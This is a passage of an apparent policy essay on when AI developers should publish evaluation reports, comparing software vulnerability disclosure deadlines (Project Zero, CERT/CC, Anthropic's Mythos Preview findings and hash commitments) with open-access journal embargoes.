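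If the biologist had read the report before launch, the company could have waited or added safeguards. Now it has to change a product that people have been using for three weeks. Customers may have built services on it, and the company would have to admit that its launch decision was wrong. It can still restrict a hosted model, but if it has released the weights, people will keep the copies they have downloaded.

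Someone writing a late report also knows that the company has already launched the model, and even an honest writer may find it easier to explain why the model is safe than to ask whether it is. Publishing on launch day removes only some of this pressure, because the company has made its decision by then too. To influence a launch, outsiders need the evidence some time before it, which usually means that the company gives a reviewer a restricted version of the report.

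A late report can still lead to better safeguards, reveal a weak test before the company uses it on the next model, and give researchers something to compare with later results. These are good reasons to publish late rather than never, but they don't justify an avoidable delay.

### Late and missing reports in China

Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card within weeks of launch. By contrast, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 Chinese releases it counted, and nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies include large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent and specialists such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

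Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis made the count. The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models with their release dates, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted numbers and substantive conclusions as results, but not general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. They found results for 31 releases and no safety disclosure for 813. The disclosures for the other 13 were perhaps too general to count.

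The method can lower the percentage because the researchers did not count a main model's result for its other sizes. If a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, it scores 12.5%. A company that releases only the largest size, with the same report, scores 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the figures to rank companies, partly because companies name and count their versions differently.

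That rule is reasonable if the sizes differ in what they can do, as GPT-2's did. It is harsher when a small version is weaker than the tested model in every important respect. Counting only each company's most capable new models would better reflect serious risks. On that narrower question, The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

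A missing result doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. DeepSeek says that it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese research institute, which assessed 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. But most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous, so readers can't match them to particular models. The count therefore covers only results that an outsider can check, and most of these models were released without any.

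### Promises about timing

Companies' promises about timing are still uneven. OpenAI promised to include details of its safety testing for GPT-6 Astra in the system card at launch, a clear deadline for that one model. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, so readers can tell when one is overdue, but a report may not arrive in time for a particular launch. The public has to rely on the system card for information at launch.

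A deadline tied to launch also needs a definition of launch. By labeling a model "experimental", as Google did, a company can give everyone access to it and still treat its release as unfinished. A developer might try the same argument under California's exemption for releases that are mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company could avoid the problem by promising to publish its report no later than the day the public can first use the model, whatever it calls that version.

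## Software vulnerabilities: disclosure deadlines and the findings of Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers have no common deadline for publishing what their tests find. People who look for flaws in software have worked with deadlines for years, under a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw privately tells the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software), then publishes the details once the vendor has released a fix, known as a patch, or once a set period has passed since the private report. This gives the vendor time to protect its users and a reason to do so quickly.

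### How long vendors get

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw. If a vendor released a patch in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. Otherwise it published them on day 90, although a vendor that was nearly ready could get two more weeks.

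Google Project Zero changed its disclosure rules in November 2026. It now discloses bugs 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The period will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

For now, the new rule gives vendors that patch quickly more time before a flaw's details come out. If a vendor patches on day 20, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 50. If it patches on day 85, they come out five days after the patch, also on day 90, instead of on day 115.

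Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of contacting the vendor, giving the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explained that a patch for something like a chip driver may have to pass from one company to another before it reaches anyone's phone, and the team hoped that early notice would speed this up. Google Project Zero's public list shows several flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. Readers learn that a flaw exists and when to expect the details. The team thinks this information is of little use to attackers, because all complex software has flaws. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) was more ambivalent, partly because Google is not a neutral party when it draws attention to flaws in other companies'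 products.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between finders and vendors, is stricter. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch is available, unless there are special circumstances such as an ongoing attack.

AI companies now find software flaws on a large scale and need their own disclosure policies. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to resolve. By contrast, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's previous 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from January 2027.

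| Finder | Deadline | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None specified |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero now | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | None; the deadline applies either way |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports made from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | About 30 days for full technical details |
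| OpenAI, 2025 policy | None by default | None specified |

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google (2015) reported a large improvement soon after Project Zero introduced deadlines. Vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws the team reported, 85% of them within 90 days. These figures exclude flaws that were still open, so they somewhat overstate how well vendors were doing.

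Google Project Zero (2019) gives later and more complete figures in a set of answers updated in July 2025. It counts 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it began to allow the two-week extension. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. Counting fixes made during the extension, the team says that vendors met the deadline 96.9% of the time. Without the extension, the figure is about 85%.

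These results are good, but they have no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, such as better tools or more fear of attacks. Project Zero also accepts that some vendors have fixed the flaws it reported before those reported by others, because only Project Zero had set a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying other fixes, which would have left users exposed to those flaws for longer.

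*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied more directly how publishing a flaw affects the speed of patching, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of information on flaws. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), found that publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

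The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long the flaws in Arora and colleagues' data had gone unpatched and questioned the belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. A simple plot can mislead because, if finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, private reports will seem to work better than they do. Arora and colleagues did examine severity and found that vendors patched severe flaws faster.

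The study used data from 2001 to 2003 and measured what happens once a flaw is public, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. It is reasonable to infer that vendors respond to that threat too, but the results don't show whether vendors should get 90 days or 30.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The right length for a disclosure deadline depends partly on how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. If other people find a given flaw at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none of them has found it after *T* years is exp(−*rT*).

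In a 2017 study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly share at 15% to 20% in another study that year. A yearly share *p* corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − *p*), so 20% gives a rate of 0.223 per year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw stays secret for 90 days is exp(−0.223 × 90/365), or 94.6%.

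| Yearly rediscovery | Rate *r* | Still unknown after 30 days | After 90 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.059 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 0.163 | 98.7% | 96.1% | 85.0% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 0.223 | 98.2% | 94.6% | 80.0% |
| Ten times the high rate (invented) | 2.231 | 83.2% | 57.7% | 10.7% |

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers looked at different flaws and counted different events. The RAND study used about 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use. Such a group has good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, and the study would have missed any that a second group had found secretly. Herr and colleagues used records of flaws in browsers and other software that many people search, and those records show when a flaw was reported more than once.

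On either estimate, other people were fairly unlikely to find a given flaw within 90 days in 2017. But if a company withholds 5,000 flaws for 90 days, the same rates imply that others will find between 70 and 270 of them. Some of those people will be attackers, and some will be researchers who report what they find.

The 2017 rediscovery rates only weakly support shorter deadlines. At the highest rate, shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery from 5.4% to 1.8%. If AI has made rediscovery ten times as fast, the same change reduces it from 42% to 17%, which is much more valuable.

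There are signs that the rate of rediscovery has risen, though nobody seems to have measured it well. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's reward programme for outside researchers receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports has probably grown too, so the proportion of duplicates has probably risen by less than that. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but gives no figure. VulnCheck, a security company, found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In a case involving the encryption software OpenSSL, another company, AISLE, had supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

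The formula is also less suitable than it used to be. It assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that discoveries are statistically independent, but two teams that run similar models on the same code may well find the same flaws in the same week.

Shorter deadlines also carry a risk. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unpatched flaws did little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack was expensive. That argument is now weaker. Anthropic says Mythos Preview built a complete attack from a published flaw in under a day, for less than $2,000. A flaw published unpatched on day 30 is therefore more dangerous than it would have been a few years ago.

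Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also warned that some vendors might stop trying. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out. Project Zero's phased timetable is a sensible response to the first worry. Hutchins' worry is harder to answer, because a deadline that makes a vendor prioritize a flaw doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix it.

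### What Anthropic published in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its best evidence of the model's hacking ability was a large collection of flaws in software that people were using. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) could not present this evidence in full without helping attackers.

Anthropic immediately published its conclusion that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also published test scores, the approximate wording of the simple prompt it had used, and some costs. In one test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic described a few patched flaws in detail.

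For the other vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues often withheld even the name of the software, because over 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched. To show how sophisticated the model's attacks could be, they described two that used older flaws, both patched more than a year before. This was a good substitute, and testers in other fields could do the same where a safe example of similar difficulty exists. However, the model's training data may have included descriptions of the old flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to explain the results, since the model had written similarly complex attacks on new flaws.

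Anthropic promised to publish certain withheld documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw, which allows 90 days for the vendor to fix it and 45 more for users to install the patch.

### How much has come out since

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

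| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Public details are even scarcer. By November the flaws had received 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and 95 of those entries were public. A reader who judged the models by the software flaws published so far would badly underestimate their abilities. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a lagging indicator of what AI models can do.

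Much of the delay comes before any deadline applies, because the deadline period starts only when the maintainer receives a report. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94% were real. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

Anthropic has also been lenient about the deadlines that do apply. By 20 August, at least 90 days had passed since it reported every flaw in the group it had disclosed to maintainers by 22 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the deadline. By contrast, Project Zero had extended its deadlines for 10 of 2,103 flaws by July 2025. Anthropic's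 leniency is understandable because it is sending thousands of reports to projects that often depend on volunteers. But maintainers will take a deadline less seriously if they expect the finder to waive it.

The public count also covers only a small part of what Mythos models have found. Companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found about 5,500 through its own open-source work between April and October. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had dropped this rule, after lawmakers and others argued that it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

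### What a hash can prove

Carlini and colleagues recognised that readers would struggle to verify claims about secret flaws, so they published cryptographic hashes of 15 withheld documents.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text, or find a second text with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash today and the document next year. Readers then run the document through the same function, and if the hashes match, the company had that exact text when it published the hash.

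Anthropic now lists every flaw that it has reported or plans to report in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November. It releases each entry in stages. It first publishes a hash and a date, then adds the severity after telling the maintainer, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a document against its hash.

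A hash doesn't show that the hidden text is true or that the company will ever publish it. Anthropic points out that its hidden files could even be empty. On 17 July, a copy of the April post on Anthropic's main website still listed all 15 hashes without the documents. The company was within its outer limit, which fell on 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the post. It is not clear how many of the 15 documents it has published since.

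The date is only as reliable as the evidence that the hash was public by then. Anthropic warns that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. A sceptical reader should use the date of the first saved copy of the page that includes the hash.

A company can also cheat by choosing which documents to reveal. It could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes helps, because readers can count the entries that remain unrevealed. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't tell whether the entry was an innocent duplicate.

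Developers could use the same method for evaluation reports. A company would publish a hash of the restricted version on launch day. An external reviewer could confirm that the hash matched the text they had read, and when the company later published the full text, anyone could check that nobody had softened it.

Readers can work out a short redaction from its hash. If a company blacks out a test score and publishes a hash of the score alone, anyone can hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the score before hashing it, and keeping that string secret until it reveals the score.

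### Where the comparison with evaluation reports fails

Coordinated disclosure suits some findings about AI models well. If someone finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix it, so a 90-day deadline would make as much sense as it does for a flaw in a web browser.

A dangerous capability differs from a software vulnerability because there may be nothing to patch. Safeguards can make the capability harder to use, but the knowledge usually remains in the model. Many organizations, such as health agencies and vaccine makers, could reduce the danger in other ways, but none of them is responsible for the model.

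| Finding | Who can act on it | When to publish the details |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software | The vendor | After a patch or a deadline |
| A way round a hosted model's safeguards | The developer | After a fix or a deadline |
| The same for an open-weight model | The developer for future versions; nobody for all existing copies | No clear point |
| A model's skill at finding software flaws | Thousands of separate vendors | The skill at once; each flaw on its own schedule |
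| A model's ability to help make a pathogen | Many bodies, each only in part | The overall result at once; the instructions perhaps never |

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws also depend on the finder being independent of the vendor. Project Zero can examine a product and publish its findings without the vendor's permission. When a developer tests its own model, the finder and the vendor are the same company, so nobody can impose a deadline on it. Outside testers who depend on the developer for access often have little more power to set one. A deadline for evaluation reports would therefore have to come from a law or from a contract that the tester negotiates before starting work.

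An automatic deadline would be a mistake for the most dangerous biological details. Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws relies on a patch usually arriving soon afterwards. If nobody can patch the problem, publication on day 90 only gives more people the means to cause harm.

Software also has the advantage that vulnerability reports need few recipients. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It can refuse because the vendor alone can usually write the patch. The H5N1 plan needed a channel to laboratories in many countries, and a report on a model's biological abilities might need a similar one.

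Mythos Preview falls between these cases. Anthropic could announce the model's skill at finding flaws immediately, since there was no patch for that skill to wait for. It could then set a separate disclosure schedule for each flaw, giving vendors time to fix it. If Anthropic had held back the whole report until vendors had fixed every flaw, the public would still be waiting for it, because 88% of the reported flaws were unpatched in November.

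Developers could copy Project Zero's early notice more easily than its deadline, because the notice doesn't depend on a fix. Within a week of completing a restricted report, a developer could name the model and the general subject, list who had received the full text, and give a date for publishing the withheld passages or explaining why they must stay secret. For an unreleased model, it could use a number instead of the name until launch. Attackers would learn very little from the notice, and the public would know when a report was overdue.

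## Open-access publishing: journal embargoes and two versions of one article

Academic journals have long released articles in two versions. For years, publishers sold the finished article from the day it came out, and a plainer copy became free up to 12 months later. Readers could find out which version they had and when the free one was due. Most readers of evaluation reports can't do this. Publishers defended the delay because they thought it protected their subscriptions, and several studies examined whether it did.

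### Three versions of one paper

Authors often first post a paper online as a preprint, before a journal has reviewed it. The version the journal accepts after peer review and revision is called the accepted manuscript. The publisher then edits it, lays it out and issues the version of record. Welch Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy* describes the accepted manuscript as exactly like the final article except for copy-editing and formatting, so the two should contain the same methods, results and conclusions.

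| Version | State of the text | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | No journal has reviewed it | Anyone, if the authors post it |
| Accepted manuscript | Revised after peer review | Anyone, once someone deposits it and any embargo ends |
| Version of record | Edited and laid out by the publisher | Subscribers and people who buy the article, or anyone if the publisher makes it free |

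The contract between author and publisher can allow a free version alongside the paid one. It usually gives the publisher the right to sell the article, but it may also let the author put the accepted manuscript in a repository, a free online archive. This is called green open access. Under gold open access, the version of record is free from the start, often because the author or a funder pays the publisher a fee.

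Before an author signs anything with a journal, a funder can also claim the right to share the manuscript. The NIH, which funded the H5N1 experiments, now does this. SPARC, which campaigns for open access, explains in *Update to NIH PA Policy Deadline* (2025) that researchers must grant the agency the right to publish their manuscripts without an embargo and don't have to pay a fee to comply.

The paid version still has some appeal when a free copy exists. *Final Report* (Wallace, 2012), which summarizes a large European project on free copies, describes readers' worries about how far they could trust and cite a text that was not the final one. They worried most when writing their own articles.

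### Publisher embargoes and press embargoes

A publisher's embargo delays only the free copy. The article is already on sale, and anyone at a university that subscribes can read it.

A press embargo ends when the article comes out. The journal sends journalists the full text, typically a few days early, and they agree not to report on it before a stated time. This lets them read the paper properly and ask other scientists about it, so the first news stories should be better. Early access is free, and the embargo doesn't delay the article's publication.

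The two kinds of embargo have almost opposite effects on public scrutiny, because a publisher's embargo keeps people without subscriptions out of the discussion while a paper is new, and a press embargo brings some outsiders in before publication. A press embargo gives the journal some power over journalists, who may lose early access in future if they break it, but the journal doesn't normally get to approve what they write.

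### From twelve months to none

Since 2008, the NIH has required free public access to papers from the research it funds. Authors had to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, the agency's online archive, where they had to become public within 12 months of publication. *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* notes that deposits rose dramatically when the policy took effect. By 2025, the policy had made more than 1.5 million articles free to read, according to NIH's *Accelerating Access to Research Results* (2025).

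In February 2013 the White House told other large research agencies to make similar plans, with 12 months as the suggested limit. In a second memorandum, in August 2022, it asked federal agencies to end the delay by the end of 2025. The NIH planned to do so on 31 December 2025, but its director brought the date forward. The new rule covers manuscripts that a journal accepts on or after 1 July 2025, according to UC Santa Cruz's *NIH accelerates effective date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* (2025).

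The date of acceptance can therefore make a year's difference to when the public can read a paper for free. Suppose a journal accepts two NIH-funded papers, one on 20 June 2025 and the other on 10 July, and publishes both on 1 September. The first can stay behind a paywall until 1 September 2026, but the second must be free to read on the day it is published.

Many publishers' contracts still required an embargo when the new rule began. Authors Alliance's *The NIH Public Access Policy* (2025) warned in June that this would leave authors with contradictory obligations to their funder and their publisher. The publishers have since responded in different ways:

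- **Springer Nature** told authors that its subscription route was "not a viable option" for meeting the rule and that they would need gold open access. Authors Alliance's *An Update on NIH and Publisher Guidance* (2025) reproduces the statement.
- **Elsevier** deleted a page explaining how it would deposit articles in PubMed Central. Authors Alliance found that its remaining guidance offered immediate sharing only to authors who bought gold open access.
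- **Wiley** has been harder to pin down. Duke University Medical Center Library's *2025 NIH PAP Updates* (2025) lists it among the publishers that let authors comply without paying, but R&D World reports that some of its journals restrict immediate deposit.
- **Sage, the JAMA Network, AIP Publishing and the publisher of *Science*** allow free deposit without a delay.

An author whose journal insists on an embargo has few good options. Brown University Library's *Compliance Challenges* suggests asking the publisher to drop it, or withdrawing the manuscript and submitting it elsewhere, which could mean going through peer review again. The NIH lets researchers pay publication fees from their grants, but some hadn't budgeted for them.

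The agency then proposed a cap on those fees. *Proposed NIH caps on open-access publishing fees roil scientific community* (Jacobs, 2025) quotes a schizophrenia researcher who thought the two policies together would put investigators in "an impossible position". The Association of American Publishers had lobbied against ending the embargo. One of the association's vice presidents warned that researchers might have to pay for peer review with their own money (Inside Higher Ed, 2025).

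The NIH controlled the length of the delay but not what publishers could charge, so some publishers stopped making readers wait and charged authors instead. A law that only sets a deadline for evaluation reports could have a similar side effect, because a developer could meet the deadline by putting less in the report. California's requirement for a "summary" makes this fairly easy. Any rule about timing therefore also needs to specify what the report must contain.

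### Whether embargoes protected subscriptions

The case for an embargo is that a library might cancel a journal if its readers could get the same articles free. None of the main studies tested this directly, which would require varying the length of the embargo and counting cancellations.

The most ambitious project was PEER, which ran from 2008 to 2012 with European Union funding. STM, an international association of scientific publishers, coordinated it with partners that included libraries and research organisations. Twelve publishers supplied more than 53,000 accepted manuscripts. By the end, about 19,000 of them, all with a European author, were free to read in the project's repositories.

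In early 2012 PEER ran a randomised trial with 135 journals from eight publishers. Rowlands, Clark and Nicholas (2012, *PEER Usage Study*) hid about half of the free manuscripts, 7,183 in all, from four repositories for three months. They then counted how often people downloaded the corresponding articles from the publishers' websites.

Articles with a visible free copy had more downloads from publishers than the others, an average of 17.1 against 15.3, which does not suggest that free copies took readers away from publishers. After adjusting for the articles' age and the journals' standing, Rowlands and colleagues put the increase at 11.4% (95% confidence interval 7.5% to 15.5%). They thought that search engines found the repository copies easily, which made the articles more visible in general. The increase was clear in the life and physical sciences, but in medicine, the social sciences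 and the humanities it could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that PEER's free copies didn't take downloads from publishers. It is much weaker evidence about embargoes, because most of the manuscripts reached the repositories only after their embargo had ended. The trial therefore couldn't show what would have happened if the free copies had come out on the first day. It compared late free copies with free copies that were harder to find, since two other repositories still had the hidden papers. In all but two journals, PEER included only the articles by European authors, so a library couldn't easily have cancelled a journal because of it.

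PEER also collected figures by length of embargo. In an accompanying report, Rowlands, Clark and colleagues (2012) counted 25,332 repository downloads of papers with no embargo and 26,432 of those with a 12-month embargo. They cautiously suggested that repository users may not mind waiting. But these are totals for groups of papers that differed in other ways, and the 12-month group was also more than twice as popular on the publishers' websites. Each publisher chose its embargoes with its journals' finances in mind, so the journals with the most to lose may have had the longest embargoes.

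Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, studied more than 13,000 articles in 14 biomedical journals run by scientific societies. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *PubMed Central Reduces Publisher Traffic, Study Shows* (2013), he found instead that journals lost readers when articles became free in the PubMed Central archive after 12 months, and that the loss seemed to be growing. Yandell's *Is PubMed Hurting Scientific Journals?* adds that this happened even when the journals offered the same articles free themselves.

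Both results may be right. Biomedical researchers already used PubMed Central heavily, while PEER's repositories were new and small, so PEER was more likely to lead readers to a publisher than to replace it. However, Davis's study was not randomised, and the readers he counted as lost had moved from one free copy to another. That would matter to a society that sells advertising, but these readers hadn't avoided paying for anything.

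Davis (2013), in *What is the Lifespan of a Research Article?*, also measured how long articles stay in use, covering 2,812 journals from 13 publishers. For each journal, he took a sample of downloads, usually from a single month, and found the median age of the downloaded articles, which he called the usage half-life. It was typically three to four years, and under a year for only 3% of the journals. Price (2013), in *New Study Looks at Usage Patterns of Academic Journal Articles*, reports that the publishers' association paid for the study but described it as independent.

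Publishers could use this result to argue for longer embargoes. If use of an article fades at a steady rate, with a half-life of *h* years, the share of its lifetime use that falls within the first *T* years is 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*). With a half-life of three and a half years and an embargo of one year, that is 1 − 2^(−1/3.5), or 18%, so 82% of the use comes after the free copy is available. Use of real articles doesn't fade so smoothly, but a 12-month embargo evidently covers a small part of most articles' lives.

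It doesn't follow that libraries will cancel subscriptions. In SPARC's *Open Library Letter on “Journal Usage Half-Life” and Embargo Periods*, the heads of dozens of North American libraries replied that they didn't use half-lives when deciding what to cancel, and that they bought many journals in large bundles. They pointed out that no publisher had reported losing subscriptions in nearly six years of the NIH policy. Libraries have an interest in shorter embargoes, but they are also the ones who decide whether to cancel.

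The lack of reported losses does little to show that embargoes are unnecessary, because it would also be expected if a 12-month embargo worked perfectly. Better support for the letter's case comes from a committee of the British House of Commons, which in 2013 saw no evidence that short embargoes, or having none, cause cancellations.

Publishers did have a survey suggesting that they would. In 2012 two British trade bodies, the Publishers Association and the Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers (ALPSP), asked libraries whether they would keep subscribing if all journal articles became free after six months, and received 210 replies. Ogg (2012) reports that 56% of libraries would keep all their subscriptions in science, technology and medicine, but only 35% would in the arts, humanities and social sciences. For the sciences, the Royal Society of Biology's *Embargo periods*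 reports that 34% would cut back and 10% would cancel.

These numbers are weak evidence of what libraries would do. The survey asked one hypothetical question, and the organisers hadn't chosen the libraries at random. Poynder (2012), in *OA Interviews*, pressed ALPSP's chief executive, Audrey McCulloch, on these points, and she called the results an "opinion piece". The consultant who wrote the report chaired ALPSP's research committee. When an earlier ALPSP survey, in 2006, asked librarians how they decided what to cancel, they ranked relevance, usage and price above the availability of free copies.

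One of the survey's figures also changed meaning as people repeated it. Times Higher Education's *Open access will bankrupt us, publishers’ report claims* (2012) correctly states that 65% of libraries would cancel at least some journals in the humanities and social sciences. Poynder's introduction instead says that libraries would cancel 65% of those journals, which would be far worse for publishers.

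High-energy physics may offer a better test, because nearly all its papers have been free online for decades, usually with no embargo. A commenter on Poynder's interview wrote that the field's two main society publishers had found no link between the growth of free copies and their subscriptions. This evidence is second-hand, and the commenter added that the publishers' journals were cheap enough for most active researchers' institutions to afford, so an expensive journal might do worse.

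In its closing statement to PEER (2012), STM itself objected that funders kept adopting six-month embargoes without hard evidence that these protected journals. The same objection applies to 12-month embargoes. The NIH's new rule should provide some evidence, but less than it might have, because publishers that charge for immediate access have partly shielded themselves from the change.

Suber (2014) rejects the premise that public policy should put protecting publishers' revenue ahead of maximising access to publicly funded research. If he is right, a proven loss of subscriptions would not be enough to justify an embargo. The loss would also have to do more harm than the delay, perhaps by closing journals that organise useful peer review.

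### What the delay cost readers

How much embargoes limit reading is easier to measure than how much they benefit publishers, because researchers can make randomly chosen articles free. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, ran this experiment on 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals. The free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and, judging by internet addresses, 23% more visitors than the others.

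A larger trial followed in 36 journals, including some in the social sciences and humanities. Downloads of free articles nearly doubled in the first year, according to EASE's *A randomized controlled trial of scientific journal publishing* (2011). But other researchers didn't cite the free articles any more often over three years. A plausible explanation, given in *Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011), is that most people who write scientific papers work at universities with good subscriptions. Free access mainly benefits people who use research but rarely publish it.

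Citations don't count readers such as a nurse who uses a trial report to decide how to treat a patient. If publishers or funders had judged the harm of embargoes only by citations, they would have found no harm. *Is Biblioleaks Inevitable?* predicted that paywalls would hurt clinicians and the public most, since they have the fewest other ways to get an article. It calculated that only about 13% of articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, were free in PubMed Central at the time. Use of PEER's repositories came largely from developing countries, which suggests that readers there were also missing out.

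Restricted evaluation reports may have a similar hidden drawback. If developers and government institutes share the full text among themselves, specialists may feel well informed and would report few complaints in a survey. A hospital deciding whether to use the model, or a local official planning for emergencies, would still have only the public version.

Delay also harms an evaluation report more than it harms most articles, such as physiology papers, because AI models go out of date quickly. If interest in a report had a half-life of three months, the formula above implies that 1 − 2^(−4), or about 94%, of its use would fall within a 12-month embargo. That half-life is hypothetical, but Anthropic released a general-use successor to Claude Mythos Preview in less than three months.

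### How much the versions differ

A free copy is a good substitute only if it has the same content as the paid one. In *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions*, Klein and colleagues used standard measures of similarity to compare the text of preprints with that of the published articles, and found that it generally changed very little. The preprints came from two servers, one mainly for physics, mathematics and computing and the other for biology. The accepted manuscript is later than the preprint, so it should usually be even closer to the version of record.

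Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same conclusion. Replacing "reduced" with "did not reduce" alters two or three words in a paper of several thousand and barely lowers a similarity score.

Brierley and colleagues (2022) therefore had people read the abstracts as well as using software. They looked at preprints in biology and medicine that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The abstract's conclusions showed a definite change in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes didn't alter the basic message. The COVID-19 papers may have changed more because their authors were working in a hurry on a new disease.

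Both studies left out preprints that no journal had published, so they probably missed some of the worst. The COVID-19 papers had also reached a journal within a few months, so reviewers may have found relatively little wrong with them. The results are reassuring about preprints that go on to be published, but a reader of a new preprint doesn't know whether it will be one of them.

### Labels, links and corrections

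Readers can cope with several versions if they know which one they have. In 2008 NISO, an American standards body, and ALPSP recommended names for the stages of an article, including "accepted manuscript", "version of record" and "corrected version of record". Each label has a fixed meaning, so someone who sees "accepted manuscript" knows that the text has passed peer review and lacks only the publisher's editing.

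Writers still use the names for article versions inconsistently. Rowlands and colleagues called PEER's manuscripts "preprints" throughout, although journals had already reviewed and accepted them. A reader who took the word in its usual sense would think the trial had tested much rougher texts.

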